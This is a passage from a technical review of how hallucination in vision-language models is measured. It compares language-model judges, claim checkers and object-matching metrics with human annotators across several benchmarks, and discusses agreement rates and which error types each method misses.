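A vision-language model used as a judge did much better. Cheng and colleagues had it compare each model's captions with those of three baseline models on 600 images, and the resulting ranking had a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking. But the human votes reflect overall quality, because the guidelines told voters to penalise hallucinations strictly and also to reward captions that covered more of the image. A model could therefore rank well despite making a few more false statements than its rivals.

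In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024), older caption metrics also failed to agree with people's scores for ten models. A metric that compares each caption with an annotated map of the image's objects, attributes and relations did agree with them, and more closely than a language model that graded the captions directly.

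## How often does a language-model judge agree with a person about the same answer?

Rankings compare total scores, which can match even when a judge and a person disagree about many individual answers. A more direct check is to have both assess the same answers. Three teams have done this for MMHal-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from a text reference. Sun and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found agreement in 85 of 100 cases. In Apple's *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's score in 75 of 96 cases (78%).

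### Three figures for one benchmark

The three teams asked people to judge different things.

| Team | What people checked | Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | whether the answer contains a hallucination | LLaVA 13B and IDEFICS 80B, neither preference-trained | 94% |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | which of two answers is better, or a tie | six models, three of them preference-trained | 85 of 100 |
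| Amirloo and colleagues | GPT-4's score for the answer | two models from their experiments | 75 of 96 |

The 94% needs a correction for chance. By GPT-4's count, 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's contained a hallucination, so a judge that rejected every answer unread would have been right about 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that two judges would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

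kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If people rejected answers about as often as GPT-4 did, chance agreement is 0.725² + 0.275² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.86 (computed), which is high. Pairs of SHEEP annotators agreed only about 70% of the time on whether a random model output contained a hallucination, though SHEEP's questions were designed to be difficult.

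The test was probably easy for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which LLaVA 13B, one of the two models in the check, hallucinated. The reference answers therefore probably cover the points that LLaVA got wrong, but they may not mention other models' mistakes.

The check by Yu, Zhang and colleagues covered six models: LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, GPT-4V, OmniLMM and the two RLAIF-V models. OmniLMM counts as preference-trained, like the RLAIF-V models, because Yu, Yao and colleagues built it with the RLHF-V method. Of the 15 possible pairings, 12 include at least one of these three preference-trained models, so about 80 of the 100 sampled comparisons should involve one. The 85% is therefore more relevant than the 94% to how GPT-4 judges answers from preference-trained models.

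This agreement figure is also of a different kind, because Yu, Zhang and colleagues converted GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 6 into a win, a loss or a tie, and 34 of the 100 comparisons were ties. If both answers received a 2 and a person thought one was clearly better, that counted as a disagreement, even though GPT-4 might have been right that both contained a hallucination. Anywhere from none to all of the disagreements could be of this kind.

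Amirloo and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed some answers that contained hallucinations and rejected some correct answers, often because the correct answers included more detail than the reference. It also underrated how helpful many answers were, so some of the 21 disagreements may be about informativeness rather than hallucination. The sample is small (the 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 15% to 31%), but even the low end is more than double the 6% that Sun and colleagues' figure implies.

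The lower agreement figures come from checks that included newer and preference-trained models, which could mean that GPT-4 judges such models less well. But the tasks also differed, and none of the three teams measured agreement for the same model before and after preference training.

### Two counts of the same 96 questions

Yu, Yao and colleagues distrusted GPT-4's hallucination verdicts, so they had people judge the answers to the 96 questions and used GPT-4 only to score informativeness. Several of the same researchers later worked on RLAIF-V, which used GPT-4's verdicts again. Four models appear in both papers, so the human and GPT-4 verdicts can be roughly compared.

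| Model | People, in Yu, Yao and colleagues | GPT-4, in Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Difference in answers (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% | 38.5% | 13 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 62.5% | 3 |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% | 51.0% | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3 |

GPT-4 found fewer hallucinated answers than people did for all four models. However, the two teams may have generated the answers in separate runs, so people and GPT-4 may not have read the same text. Results can differ between papers even with the same model and the same kind of judge. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 57% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers in Sun and colleagues' paper and 62.5% in the RLAIF-V paper, a gap of about five answers. Three of the four differences between people and GPT-4 in the table are smaller than that.

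Only Qwen-VL-Chat has a clearly larger gap between the human and GPT-4 counts. People found hallucinations in 50 of 96 answers from both Qwen-VL-Chat and RLHF-V, while GPT-4 found them in 37 and 49. Judged by GPT-4's counts alone, Qwen-VL-Chat, which had no preference training, would appear to do much better than RLHF-V on these questions.

The near match for RLHF-V doesn't show that GPT-4 judged its answers well. Suppose GPT-4 and people disagreed about 21 of the 96 answers, the number that Amirloo and colleagues found. Because their totals differ by one, GPT-4 would have passed 11 answers that people rejected and rejected 10 that people passed. It would have caught 39 of the 50 hallucinated answers (78% sensitivity) and passed 36 of the 46 clean ones (78% specificity). The totals would also be 49 and 50 if GPT-4 had disagreed with people about only one answer.

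### When people prefer the trained model and the rate stays flat

Sun and colleagues also compared their model before and after preference training. Three evaluators read both versions' answers to the same image and question and voted for the better one, without knowing which version wrote which answer. The table shows their votes beside the two versions' hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, as judged by GPT-4.

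| Size | Before training better | After training better | Tie | GPT-4's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 20 | 35 | 41 | 67% → 68% |
| 13B | 11 | 49 | 36 | 55% → 57% |

People preferred the trained 13B model 49 to 11, a margin far too wide for chance, while GPT-4 counted about two more hallucinated answers after training than before. Both results can be right, because Sun and colleagues ran the human study to find out whether training had made the model more helpful, and the evaluators chose the better answer overall. An answer can be more useful and contain just as many false statements. The slight rise in GPT-4's average rating, which is higher for more informative answers, fits this explanation.

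The other possibility is that training removed hallucinations and GPT-4 missed the improvement. The votes can't rule this out, because the evaluators didn't mark false statements. The later human count gives it little support, though. Yu, Yao and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in 63 of the trained 13B model's 96 answers, more than GPT-4 had found. They didn't check answers from the model before this training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

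### A longer reference

Both teams that found lower agreement blame the text reference, because GPT-4 has to guess about details the reference doesn't mention. Longer answers make the problem worse, as an example from Sun and colleagues shows. The question is "Where is this photo taken?", and the human-written answer infers from a slogan, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", that it is an airport in Houston. LLaVA replied briefly that the photo was taken at an airport. LLaVA-RLHF replied that it was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, that a large sign in the background gives the airport's name, and that the scene includes several people, handbags and suitcases.

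A judge can easily check LLaVA's reply against the reference. For LLaVA-RLHF's reply, object names may confirm the people and the luggage, but the reference doesn't include whether this is the baggage claim, which Houston airport it is or what is written on the sign. GPT-4 has to guess at these details, and each one is another chance for it to be wrong.

One remedy is to write down far more of the picture, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues did in RefoMB's 706-word descriptions. They produced these in stages:

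1. GPT-4V described each image six times, in response to six prompts about different aspects such as style, events and individual components.
2. GPT-4 merged the six texts into one draft.
3. Annotators with strong English added missing details and corrected errors.
4. At least two graduate students verified each description, and every text went through at least three rounds of changes.

GPT-4 uses a reference description of each image to decide which of two answers is more trustworthy and which is more helpful. The descriptions for the 120 images total about 85,000 words (computed), so extending this remedy to more images would take a lot of work.

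People agreed with 96 of 100 decisions on RefoMB and 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. RefoMB produced 9 ties, compared with 34 for MMHal-Bench. Its advantage could therefore come partly from comparing answers directly instead of giving each a coarse rating, and partly from the longer text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

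In both checks the annotator saw the verdict and marked it "agree" or "disagree". A person who might have called a close case a tie can easily accept a stated winner, so both figures are probably somewhat high. Comparing them is safer than relying on either alone, since the same procedure produced both. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination in text-only models, used a stricter design in which annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response, but not GPT-4o's verdict. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 180 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. GPT-4o had labelled half of those answers as hallucinated. *CrossHallu* also used different material, so the gap between 96% and 91% doesn't measure the effect of showing the verdict.

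RefoMB may also favor GPT-4V, which drafted the image descriptions and is the opponent in every comparison. If one of GPT-4V's mistakes about an image survived the corrections, GPT-4 would treat it as fact and mark down a rival that described the image correctly.

### A judge that sees the image

Yu, Zhang and colleagues considered using GPT-4V, which can see the picture, as the judge for RefoMB. They rejected it because it often got the existence and number of objects wrong. Human annotators had also found hallucinations in nearly half of GPT-4V's own answers. A judge that misreads a picture will accept a false claim that matches its misreading.

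A little later, Amirloo and colleagues introduced MMHALBench-Vision, which keeps the questions, references, prompt and scoring of MMHal-Bench but also gives the judge the image. They report that this judge's verdicts were closer to their own than the text-only verdicts were, but they give no agreement rate. They also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge, so the improvement could come from the stronger model as well as from the image.

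The choice of judge changed the conclusions about training. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 7B with DPO in several ways. One version used POVID, a fixed set of answer pairs. GPT-4V had made the worse answer in each pair by inserting errors into the good one. Online-DPO had the model write new answers during training while a larger model ranked them, and Mixed-DPO combined the two sources. The figures are average ratings from 0 to 6, and higher is better.

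| Version of LLaVA 1.6 7B | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Online-DPO | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed-DPO | 2.83 | 3.10 |

The text-only judge rated the model slightly worse after Online-DPO and Mixed-DPO. The judge with the image rated it better after both, and rated Mixed-DPO the best of the three. The main results include nine trained versions of this model. The judge with the image rated eight of them above the starting model, while the text-only judge rated only three above it, so the judges disagreed about the direction of the change for five of the nine (computed).

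Some of these changes could be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error of an average over 96 questions is about 0.2, as large as several of the changes in the table. Nobody counted hallucinations in these versions by hand, so the evidence for the judge that saw the image comes from Amirloo and colleagues' general review of GPT-4's mistakes. Still, a developer who picked a training method using the text-only scores would have discarded Mixed-DPO, which the judge that saw the image ranked first.

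The judge's method matters too. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues chose a labeller for RLAIF-V's training pairs, they checked how often people agreed with its labels about which of two answers was better. The labeller was LLaVA-NeXT, which takes the image as input.

| How the labeller judged the two answers | People agreed |
|---|---|
| one overall score for each answer | 66.7% |
| each claim separately, compared by share of rejected claims | 83.3% |
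| each claim separately, compared by number of rejected claims | 96.7% |

Checking claims one at a time raised the judge's agreement with people from poor to nearly perfect. The last two rows may differ because people seem to prefer the answer with fewer false statements, even when the other answer has enough true statements to have a lower share of false ones. For comparison, people agreed with 92.3% of the labels in VL-Feedback, the GPT-4V-ranked data used to train Silkie. The samples behind the table were probably small, since all three figures are multiples of 1/30, so a difference of a few points means little. The 30-point gap between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be chance.

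### Newer judges and harder pictures

Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, largely because the answers vary in difficulty. *HALP* (2026) studies whether a model's internal state can predict a hallucination before the model writes anything. Three experts labelled a stratified sample of 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. The experts also agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.89. SHEEP's annotators agreed far less, which suggests that most of the 200 cases were clear-cut. Agreement also depends on the share of hallucinated answers in the sample. In five of the eight application domains that *HALP* lists, about 10% of answers or fewer were hallucinated, so a judge that labelled every answer as free of hallucination would match people about 90% of the time or more.

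*SEAM*'s judge did about as well on answers from GPT-5.2. By contrast, GPT-4o with the image correctly judged only 68.3% of Guo and colleagues' object descriptions, where guessing would have scored about 50%. A high score on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how the same kind of judge will do on another.

A judge can also agree with people that an answer is false but disagree about why. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3, with access to the image, label model outputs before people saw them. It labelled the French answer about the grazing black sheep a mischaracterization, but all three annotators called it an invention. This would count as agreement in a response-level rate but not in rates for each type of error.

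To bring their judges closer to people, Ehsan and colleagues gave the models they had not fine-tuned six human-annotated examples before each judgment. They chose examples whose images, questions and responses resembled those being judged, and which had at least three hallucinated spans each. These examples give the judge plenty of errors to learn from, but they may also bias it toward finding several in every answer, when most annotations of randomly chosen SHEEP outputs mark none.

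Specialised images are a harder test. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) put 2,023 questions about aerial and satellite pictures to seven models. The questions asked, for example, whether an image is in colour or what kind of land it shows. Experts in the field scored 300 randomly chosen answers from each model, giving 1 for an answer free of hallucination, 0 for an obvious hallucination and 0.5 where the picture was too coarse to tell. Qwen-VL-Max, a large commercial model, was given the image and the correct answer and judged the answers to all 2,023 questions. A small Qwen2-VL model, which Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned as a cheap local checker, judged them without the correct answer. The table shows the share of answers that each found free of hallucination.

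| Model | Experts | Qwen-VL-Max | Local checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 69.0% | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| VHM | 68.3% | 60.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.4% | 87.4% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 67.0% | 62.6% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.2% | 50.1% | 70.8% |
| GeoChat | 44.2% | 40.4% | 68.6% |
| LHRS-Bot | 36.3% | 37.0% | 56.0% |

Qwen-VL-Max's pass rates differed from the experts' by 3.8 points on average (computed). The standard error of a rate from 300 answers is nearly 3 points, so sampling could account for much of that difference. However, comparing totals doesn't show how often the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on the same answer. The results by type of question suggest that errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For LLaVA-1.5, the overall rates differ by only 3 points, but experts passed 84.6% of answers about the overall scene and Qwen-VL-Max passed 57.5%. Experts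 passed 56.0% of answers about whether an object was present, and Qwen-VL-Max passed 66.0%. The experts' scene figure is rough because it comes from a small part of their 300 answers, but a 27-point gap is still large.

Qwen-VL-Max scored only two models higher than the experts did, and Qwen2-VL was the only one of these among the experts' top four. The experts' scores for those four were within two points of each other, but Qwen-VL-Max scored Qwen2-VL six points above the next best. A judge may be more lenient toward a model from its own family, perhaps because the two misread pictures in similar ways. However, the judge's score for Qwen2-VL was only 2.6 points above the experts', which is less than one standard error, so this is only weak evidence of leniency.

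Zhou and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. They measured error as the gap between the judge's rate and the experts' rate, as a percentage of the experts' rate, averaged over the seven models. Asking Qwen-VL-Max to reason step by step cut the error from 11.2% to 6.4%. When the judge answered directly, withholding the correct answer raised the error only from 11.2% to 11.6%. But on questions about the image itself, such as its resolution or whether it is in colour, withholding it raised the error from 19% to 59%. The judge could therefore largely rely on the image for objects and scenes, but needed the correct answer for technical properties.

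The local checker overrated all seven models, by 14 points on average (computed). It judged about 87% of the answers in its validation set correctly, but Qwen-VL-Max had written those answers, including the deliberately false ones, and the checker had trained on more of the same kind. That accuracy didn't carry over to the mistakes the seven models actually made. The checker overrated VHM and LHRS-Bot-Nova by about 6 points and GeoChat by 24, so it placed GeoChat 6 points behind VHM, while the experts had put the gap at 24.

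## Which errors do the metrics miss, and which do they count wrongly?

On the aerial images, Qwen-VL-Max came close to the experts' totals partly because it was too strict about scenes and too lenient about objects. Many automated metrics both miss real errors and flag accurate statements, and the balance depends on the type of error. The table shows whether each family of metrics overcounts or undercounts. "Undercounts" means the family misses many real errors of that type. Accurate statements that a metric wrongly flags don't belong to any error type, so for most families overcounting appears only in the last column, which compares the metric's total with the human total.

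| Metric family | Objects | Attributes | Positions and relations | Numbers | Unfounded inference | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object matching | overcounts COCO objects, undercounts others | undercounts (not covered) | undercounts (not covered) | undercounts (not covered) | undercounts (not covered) | undercounts |
| Text-only judge | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | undercounts slightly |
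| Yes/no probes | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Claim checking | undercounts (catches 77%) | undercounts (catches 74%) | undercounts (catches 72%) | not measured | undercounts (skips analysis) | overcounts |
| Judge that sees the image | undercounts (catches 62%) | undercounts (catches 43%) | undercounts (catches 39%) | undercounts | not measured | undercounts |
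| Learned detector | undercounts (catches 64%) | undercounts (catches 63%) | undercounts (catches 65%) | not measured | not measured | roughly right |

The percentages come from R2-HalBench, the 3,000 object descriptions that Guo and colleagues had people label. FaithScore represents claim checking, and VBackChecker represents the learned detector. The judge that sees the image is GPT-4o when it explains its verdict.

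### Errors an object list can't cover

A perfect object metric would still miss nearly 59% of the errors that people corrected in Muffin's answers. It would miss a similar share of flawed answers. For MHumanEval, Yu, Yao and colleagues published the share of answers with an object error and the share with any error. The difference is the share of answers with errors but no object errors. The counts below, out of 146 answers, are computed from those rates.

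| Model | Answers with a hallucination | With an object error | With other errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 | 49 | 60 (55%) |
| RLHF-V | 81 | 32 | 49 (60%) |
| GPT-4V | 67 | 33 | 34 (51%) |

A perfect object metric would miss 49 of RLHF-V's 81 flawed answers, because people found object errors in only 32. Adding tests for positions and numbers would help, but would still miss at least 17 answers that contain only other errors, such as wrong colours or actions. People found position errors in 11 answers and number errors in 21, so at most 64 of the 81 (32 + 11 + 21) contain an object, position or number error.

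The share of object errors differs between studies. In R2-HalBench, 61.2% of the hallucinations concern objects, 24.0% attributes and 14.8% relations. In *HalDec-Bench*, attribute errors are the largest class for many of the models. Some of the difference comes from how the studies define the classes. *HalDec-Bench* uses "object" for a wrong noun, such as calling a dog a cat, and "illusion" for a thing that isn't there. The survey by Chen and colleagues also counts wrong numbers and locations as object-level errors. Percentages for "objects" are therefore comparable only if the studies define the class the same way.

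A metric based on COCO's object list can't catch every object error. Yu, Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4V falsely mentioned "exhaust", "hood" and "bottle" in describing one image. Only "bottle" is on COCO's list, so CHAIR could catch that error but would miss the other two. *OVFact* (2025) points out that a model can improve its CHAIR score by naming only things outside the list. A caption that names only windows, curtains and teapots, for example, gets a perfect score whether or not the image shows any of them.

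*ALOHa* includes three tests of how much the list matters. They measure how often a metric identifies a false object in a caption known to contain an error. CHAIR succeeds if at least one object it flags is false, and ALOHa succeeds if the object it scores lowest is false.

| Captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with one object swapped for a similar one | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Captions of more varied images, with one object swapped | 14.4% | 45.2% |
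| Captions in which experts marked the errors | 6.7% | 20.3% |

The first test is the best case for CHAIR, because the swapped objects all come from COCO's own categories. The second uses images with many objects that COCO doesn't label. The third is closest to ordinary use, and there CHAIR found a false object in only about one flawed caption in fifteen. Some of these captions contain wrong verbs or relations, which neither metric is designed to detect, so a longer object list would not fix all of CHAIR's misses.

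ALOHa also misses some errors because it scores objects by similarity of meaning. In one caption, it matched a hallucinated "electric guitar" with the acoustic guitar in the reference and gave the pair a high score. It therefore has the most trouble catching mistakes that are close in meaning to the truth, such as a bus described as a car. This probably explains why it did worse than CHAIR on the first test, which swaps each object for a similar one.

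### Accurate statements that metrics flag

Object matching also flags objects that are in the image. The clearest measurement is in *CLOSE*, where both passes of blind checks found 341 of the 440 objects CHAIR flagged, so at least 78% of the flags were probably false alarms (computed). That figure is for one recent model, and CHAIR would have more real errors to flag in a model that invents more objects.

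*HalLoc* reports worse results for CHAIR on individual words, though it used artificial errors. GPT-4 inserted false details into accurate texts, and the researchers recorded which words were false. In the dataset's captions, only 3% of the words that CHAIR flagged were inserted object errors, and CHAIR found 8% of those errors. Flagging every word would have been right 1% of the time. CHAIR did better on single sentences (15% of flags correct, 12% of errors found) and on answers of about one word (27% and 15%). Six crowd workers checked 100 samples from each part of the dataset and judged 91% of the inserted errors to be false. Errors inserted by GPT-4 may differ from those that models make unprompted, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary captions.

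A metric can raise a false alarm by misreading the caption, for example by counting the colour "orange" as a fruit. This seems to be a minor cause when a language model extracts the objects, as in Object HalBench. *ALOHa* reports that GPT-3.5 found 98.6% of the objects in reference captions and made errors in about 3% of cases. Those captions were short, and long descriptions may be harder. Missing labels, as with the dog under the table in the invented caption, are probably a larger cause.

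Hedged statements also lead to miscounts. If a caption says that a dog is biting "something, possibly a Frisbee", CHAIR counts the Frisbee as a mentioned object. ALOHa drops objects that the caption marks as uncertain, and it accepts "a fork or knife" if either one is in the image. The right treatment depends on the annotators' rule for hedges. If the image has no Frisbee, ALOHa misses an error under the SHEEP rule, while CHAIR counts an error that people would not under the more lenient rule in *Tone Matters*.

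True details can also lower a caption's ALOHa score. Suppose the reference captions for the invented example mention a "table" but not a "wooden table". A caption that correctly says "wooden table" gets a less than perfect match with "table", and because the lowest-scoring object sets the score for the whole caption, that one adjective can lower it. If the references instead say "wooden table", a caption that says only "table" loses nothing, because ALOHa's reference list contains the plain noun for every phrase.

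OpenCHAIR, a version of CHAIR without a fixed list, avoids some false alarms by allowing a third verdict. According to *AdaIAT* (2026), a language model judges each object as real, hallucinated or uncertain, and the score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the total number of hallucinated and real ones. If the judge were unsure about the half-hidden dog and right about everything else, the invented caption would score 1 ÷ 5 = 20%, close to the 16.7% from the hand count. But the score also leaves out any false object the judge is unsure about.

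Amirloo and colleagues found that text-only judges flag true details as hallucinations when their reference leaves them out. The published checks give one agreement figure for all types of error, and nobody seems to have measured whether, for example, GPT-4 misjudges colours more often than counts.

Yes/no probes don't score the model's free text, so they don't directly undercount or overcount its errors, but they can mislead about which errors are common. *HalLoc* asked models yes/no questions about plausible but false combinations, such as whether a lemon beside an eggplant is purple, mixed with an equal number of questions whose answer was yes. Accuracy was 47% to 52% for attributes, 64% to 71% for relationships and 33% to 35% for scenes, where guessing would give 50%. The models answered "yes" to about 80% of the scene questions, so the low scene accuracy mainly reflects a habit of saying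 "yes" and doesn't show that scenes are the models' weakest point.

### Checkers that see the image

For checkers that compare the text with the image, R2-HalBench is the best source on errors by type, because people labelled every description and its type of error. The table shows the share of each type of error that each checker caught and the share of clean descriptions it wrongly flagged. The last column, computed from these figures, shows the hallucination rate each checker would report for the whole collection. People found hallucinations in about 48% of the descriptions.

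| Checker | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Clean text flagged | Reported rate (people: 48%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 37.5% | 23.9% | 18.6% | 6.1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 61.6% | 43.2% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 35% |
| VBackChecker | 64.2% | 63.4% | 64.9% | 39.1% | 51% |
| FaithScore | 76.7% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 55.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, verdict only | 83.1% | 86.4% | 78.4% | 83.5% | 83% |

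GPT-4o was lenient and the others were strict. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o flagged 18% of the descriptions, well under half the human rate. When asked to explain itself, it caught more hallucinations of every type but wrongly flagged three times as many clean descriptions. In both settings it was best at catching object hallucinations and worst at catching relation hallucinations. Qwen2-VL 72B flagged clean descriptions as often as hallucinated ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them.

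VBackChecker's total is close to people's (51% and 48%) only because its misses and false alarms cancel out, so comparing the totals makes it look far more reliable than it is.

False alarms also depend on length. VBackChecker wrongly flagged 24% of clean descriptions of up to five words and 49% of those with 21 to 30 words. A longer description makes more claims, so the checker has more chances to reject one by mistake. The rate doesn't keep rising with length, though, and was 44% above 50 words. The checker would overcount hallucinations more for a model that writes 25 words about each object than for one that writes five.

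*HalDec-Bench* is larger and includes newer models. It has about 104,000 sentences labelled correct or incorrect, most of them from ten captioning models and the rest paired with computer-generated images. Crowd workers labelled the sentences, and reviewers checked the labels. When the researchers re-examined 539 sentences, they found 97% of the labels correct. Annotators could mark a sentence "unknown" if an object was too small to recognise or if the sentence described something that isn't visible, such as a smell. The researchers excluded those sentences, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how checkers handle unfounded inferences.

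Each checker scored sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the image. The researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect checker gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

| Model that wrote the captions | Sentences with an error | GPT-5 as checker | Gemini 3 Pro as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
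| Share Captioner (2023) | 26.6% | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 19.1% | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 78.4 | 83.0 |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 69.8 | 75.8 |

Errors from the strongest captioners were the hardest to detect. No checker scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's sentences. CogVLM made about as few errors as GPT-4o, but both checkers caught them easily, so a low error rate doesn't by itself make errors hard to find. The researchers think stronger models understand most scenes well, so their remaining mistakes are subtle. Checkers also tend to do worse on their own text, and Gemini 3 Pro performed close to chance when checking its own captions.

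The checkers did worst on errors of number and direction, such as saying that a person who faces right is "facing left". Replacing object matching with a judge that sees the image would therefore improve coverage of colours and misidentified things more than coverage of counts.

Checkers also gave higher scores to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct. They did this even though the prompt didn't say where in the caption a sentence came from. The first sentence is usually a general overview and has fewer errors, while errors are most common in the second to fourth sentences. A checker that has learned to give high scores to overview-like sentences will be right about most of them but will miss the errors in the rest.

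Finding the false words in a sentence is harder than judging whether it contains an error. The researchers told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. A mark counted as correct if it scored at least 30% against the annotators' mark on an overlap measure like SHEEP's. The best model, a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters, marked the error correctly 24.2% of the time. The annotators' marks are uncertain too, and the researchers based their main test on sentences partly because people disagree less about those.

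*HalDec-Bench* dates from March 2026, and judges have improved since then. But *SEAM* reports agreement for its newer judge across all error types combined, so it is unclear whether direction and number are still the weak points.

### How each type changed with training

In the RLHF-V paper's ablation, the researchers retrained the model with one part of the method changed, and people counted the errors of each type at several stages. The table shows the percentage of the 146 MHumanEval answers with each type of error.

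| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Trained on VQAv2 questions only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

By human count, the share of answers with a position error fell by 54% from Muffin to RLHF-V, the share with a number error by 45% and the share with an object error by 35% (computed). Object errors, the only type that Object HalBench measures, fell least.

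Different parts of the training seem to have fixed different errors. Answers with number errors fell by 17, and training on VQAv2's short questions accounts for 13 of those. That step did not reduce errors about objects or positions, which fell only when the model also learned from people's corrections.

Plain DPO and the weighted variant had the same object rate, so an object metric would show no difference between them. If their small differences on positions and numbers are real, a developer could choose between them based on whether positions or numbers matter more.

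Image cropping is the more worrying case because a developer with only an accurate object metric would have kept it. The version trained with cropped images had the fewest answers with object errors of all (27, against 32 for RLHF-V), but it had more with position errors (20 against 11) and more flawed answers overall (87 against 81). Each of these differences is small enough to be chance, but an increase in position errors is plausible, because a crop can move an object from the left of a picture to the middle while the text still places it on the left.

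An object metric would detect some changes well. When Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on GPT-4V's detailed descriptions, the share of answers with object errors rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, while position errors rose only from 7.5% to 10.3% and number errors from 14.4% to 20.6%. The added detail was largely more objects, so most of the new errors were the kind that object matching is designed to detect.

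In the RLHF-V experiment, all three types of error improved together, so the change in the object score at least matched the direction of change in the other two. But the other types can get worse even when invented objects don't, as happened when DPO on the same corrections made Chen and Li's version of LLaVA 1.5 worse on nearly every type of error except invented objects. The starting models and training settings differed, and either or both may explain why the same data had different effects.

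### Similar totals, different errors

The newest hand-corrected evidence on types of error comes from video. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), six recent models captioned 196 clips, most of them shorter than thirty seconds. Each caption had a one-paragraph overview and a timeline that described the clip in about four consecutive windows. Trained annotators accepted or rejected the overview and each window, corrected any errors, and tagged the type of failure from a predefined list. The study covers 1,144 captions. It compares finished models and doesn't test preference training.

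Automated scores barely distinguished the overviews that annotators accepted from those they rejected. Khedia and colleagues calculated the probability that an accepted overview would score higher than a rejected one, where 0.5 is chance. BLEU, the older word-matching metric, got 0.51, and a similar metric got 0.53. Preferring the shorter overview got 0.52. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the video and listed the defects in each caption, got 0.56. It found fewer defects in its own captions (1.19 on average) than in those of the other models it judged (1.64 to 2.48). These scores measure overall quality, including omissions, not hallucination alone.

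Two models with similar acceptance rates failed in nearly opposite ways.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews accepted as written | 58.7% | 54.1% |
| Captions with a factual error | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Captions with an important omission | 23.9% | 19.3% |
| Captions that divided the clip wrongly | 18.1% | 6.8% |

The gap in accepted overviews is not statistically significant. The models differ by 16 points on factual errors, the category closest to hallucination. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the shortest captions, so part of its advantage on facts may come from saying less. Whether the two models are equally good depends on which errors matter to the user, and a single overall score doesn't distinguish between kinds of error.

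Khedia and colleagues also warn that error types can falsely seem to exclude each other when only rejected windows are analyzed. Factual errors and omissions had a correlation of −0.52 in rejected windows but −0.01 across all windows. Annotators tagged errors only in windows they rejected, and every rejected window has some error, so one without a factual error must have another kind. Published breakdowns that leave out clean answers have the same problem. If training removes object errors, the share of every other type rises even if its count stays the same. Rates per answer, such as those from MHumanEval, avoid this.

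Annotators recorded more errors when they judged the captions window by window.

| Type of failure | Captions tagged from the overview | Captions tagged from the windows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Camera movement misread | 2.7% | 12.8% |

A model misreads a camera movement when, for example, it describes a pan as objects rolling across a table. Khedia and colleagues suggest two reasons for the large increase in this type of error. The timeline has a separate field for the camera, so the model has to make a claim there that it can avoid in the overview. An annotator who reads a whole paragraph may also let an error pass if the general account seems right. A third reason is that the timeline is longer, with a median of 224 words compared with 64 to 95 for the overview, so it has room for more errors. Because the texts differ,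 the figures don't show how many errors people would miss in the same text if they read it less closely.

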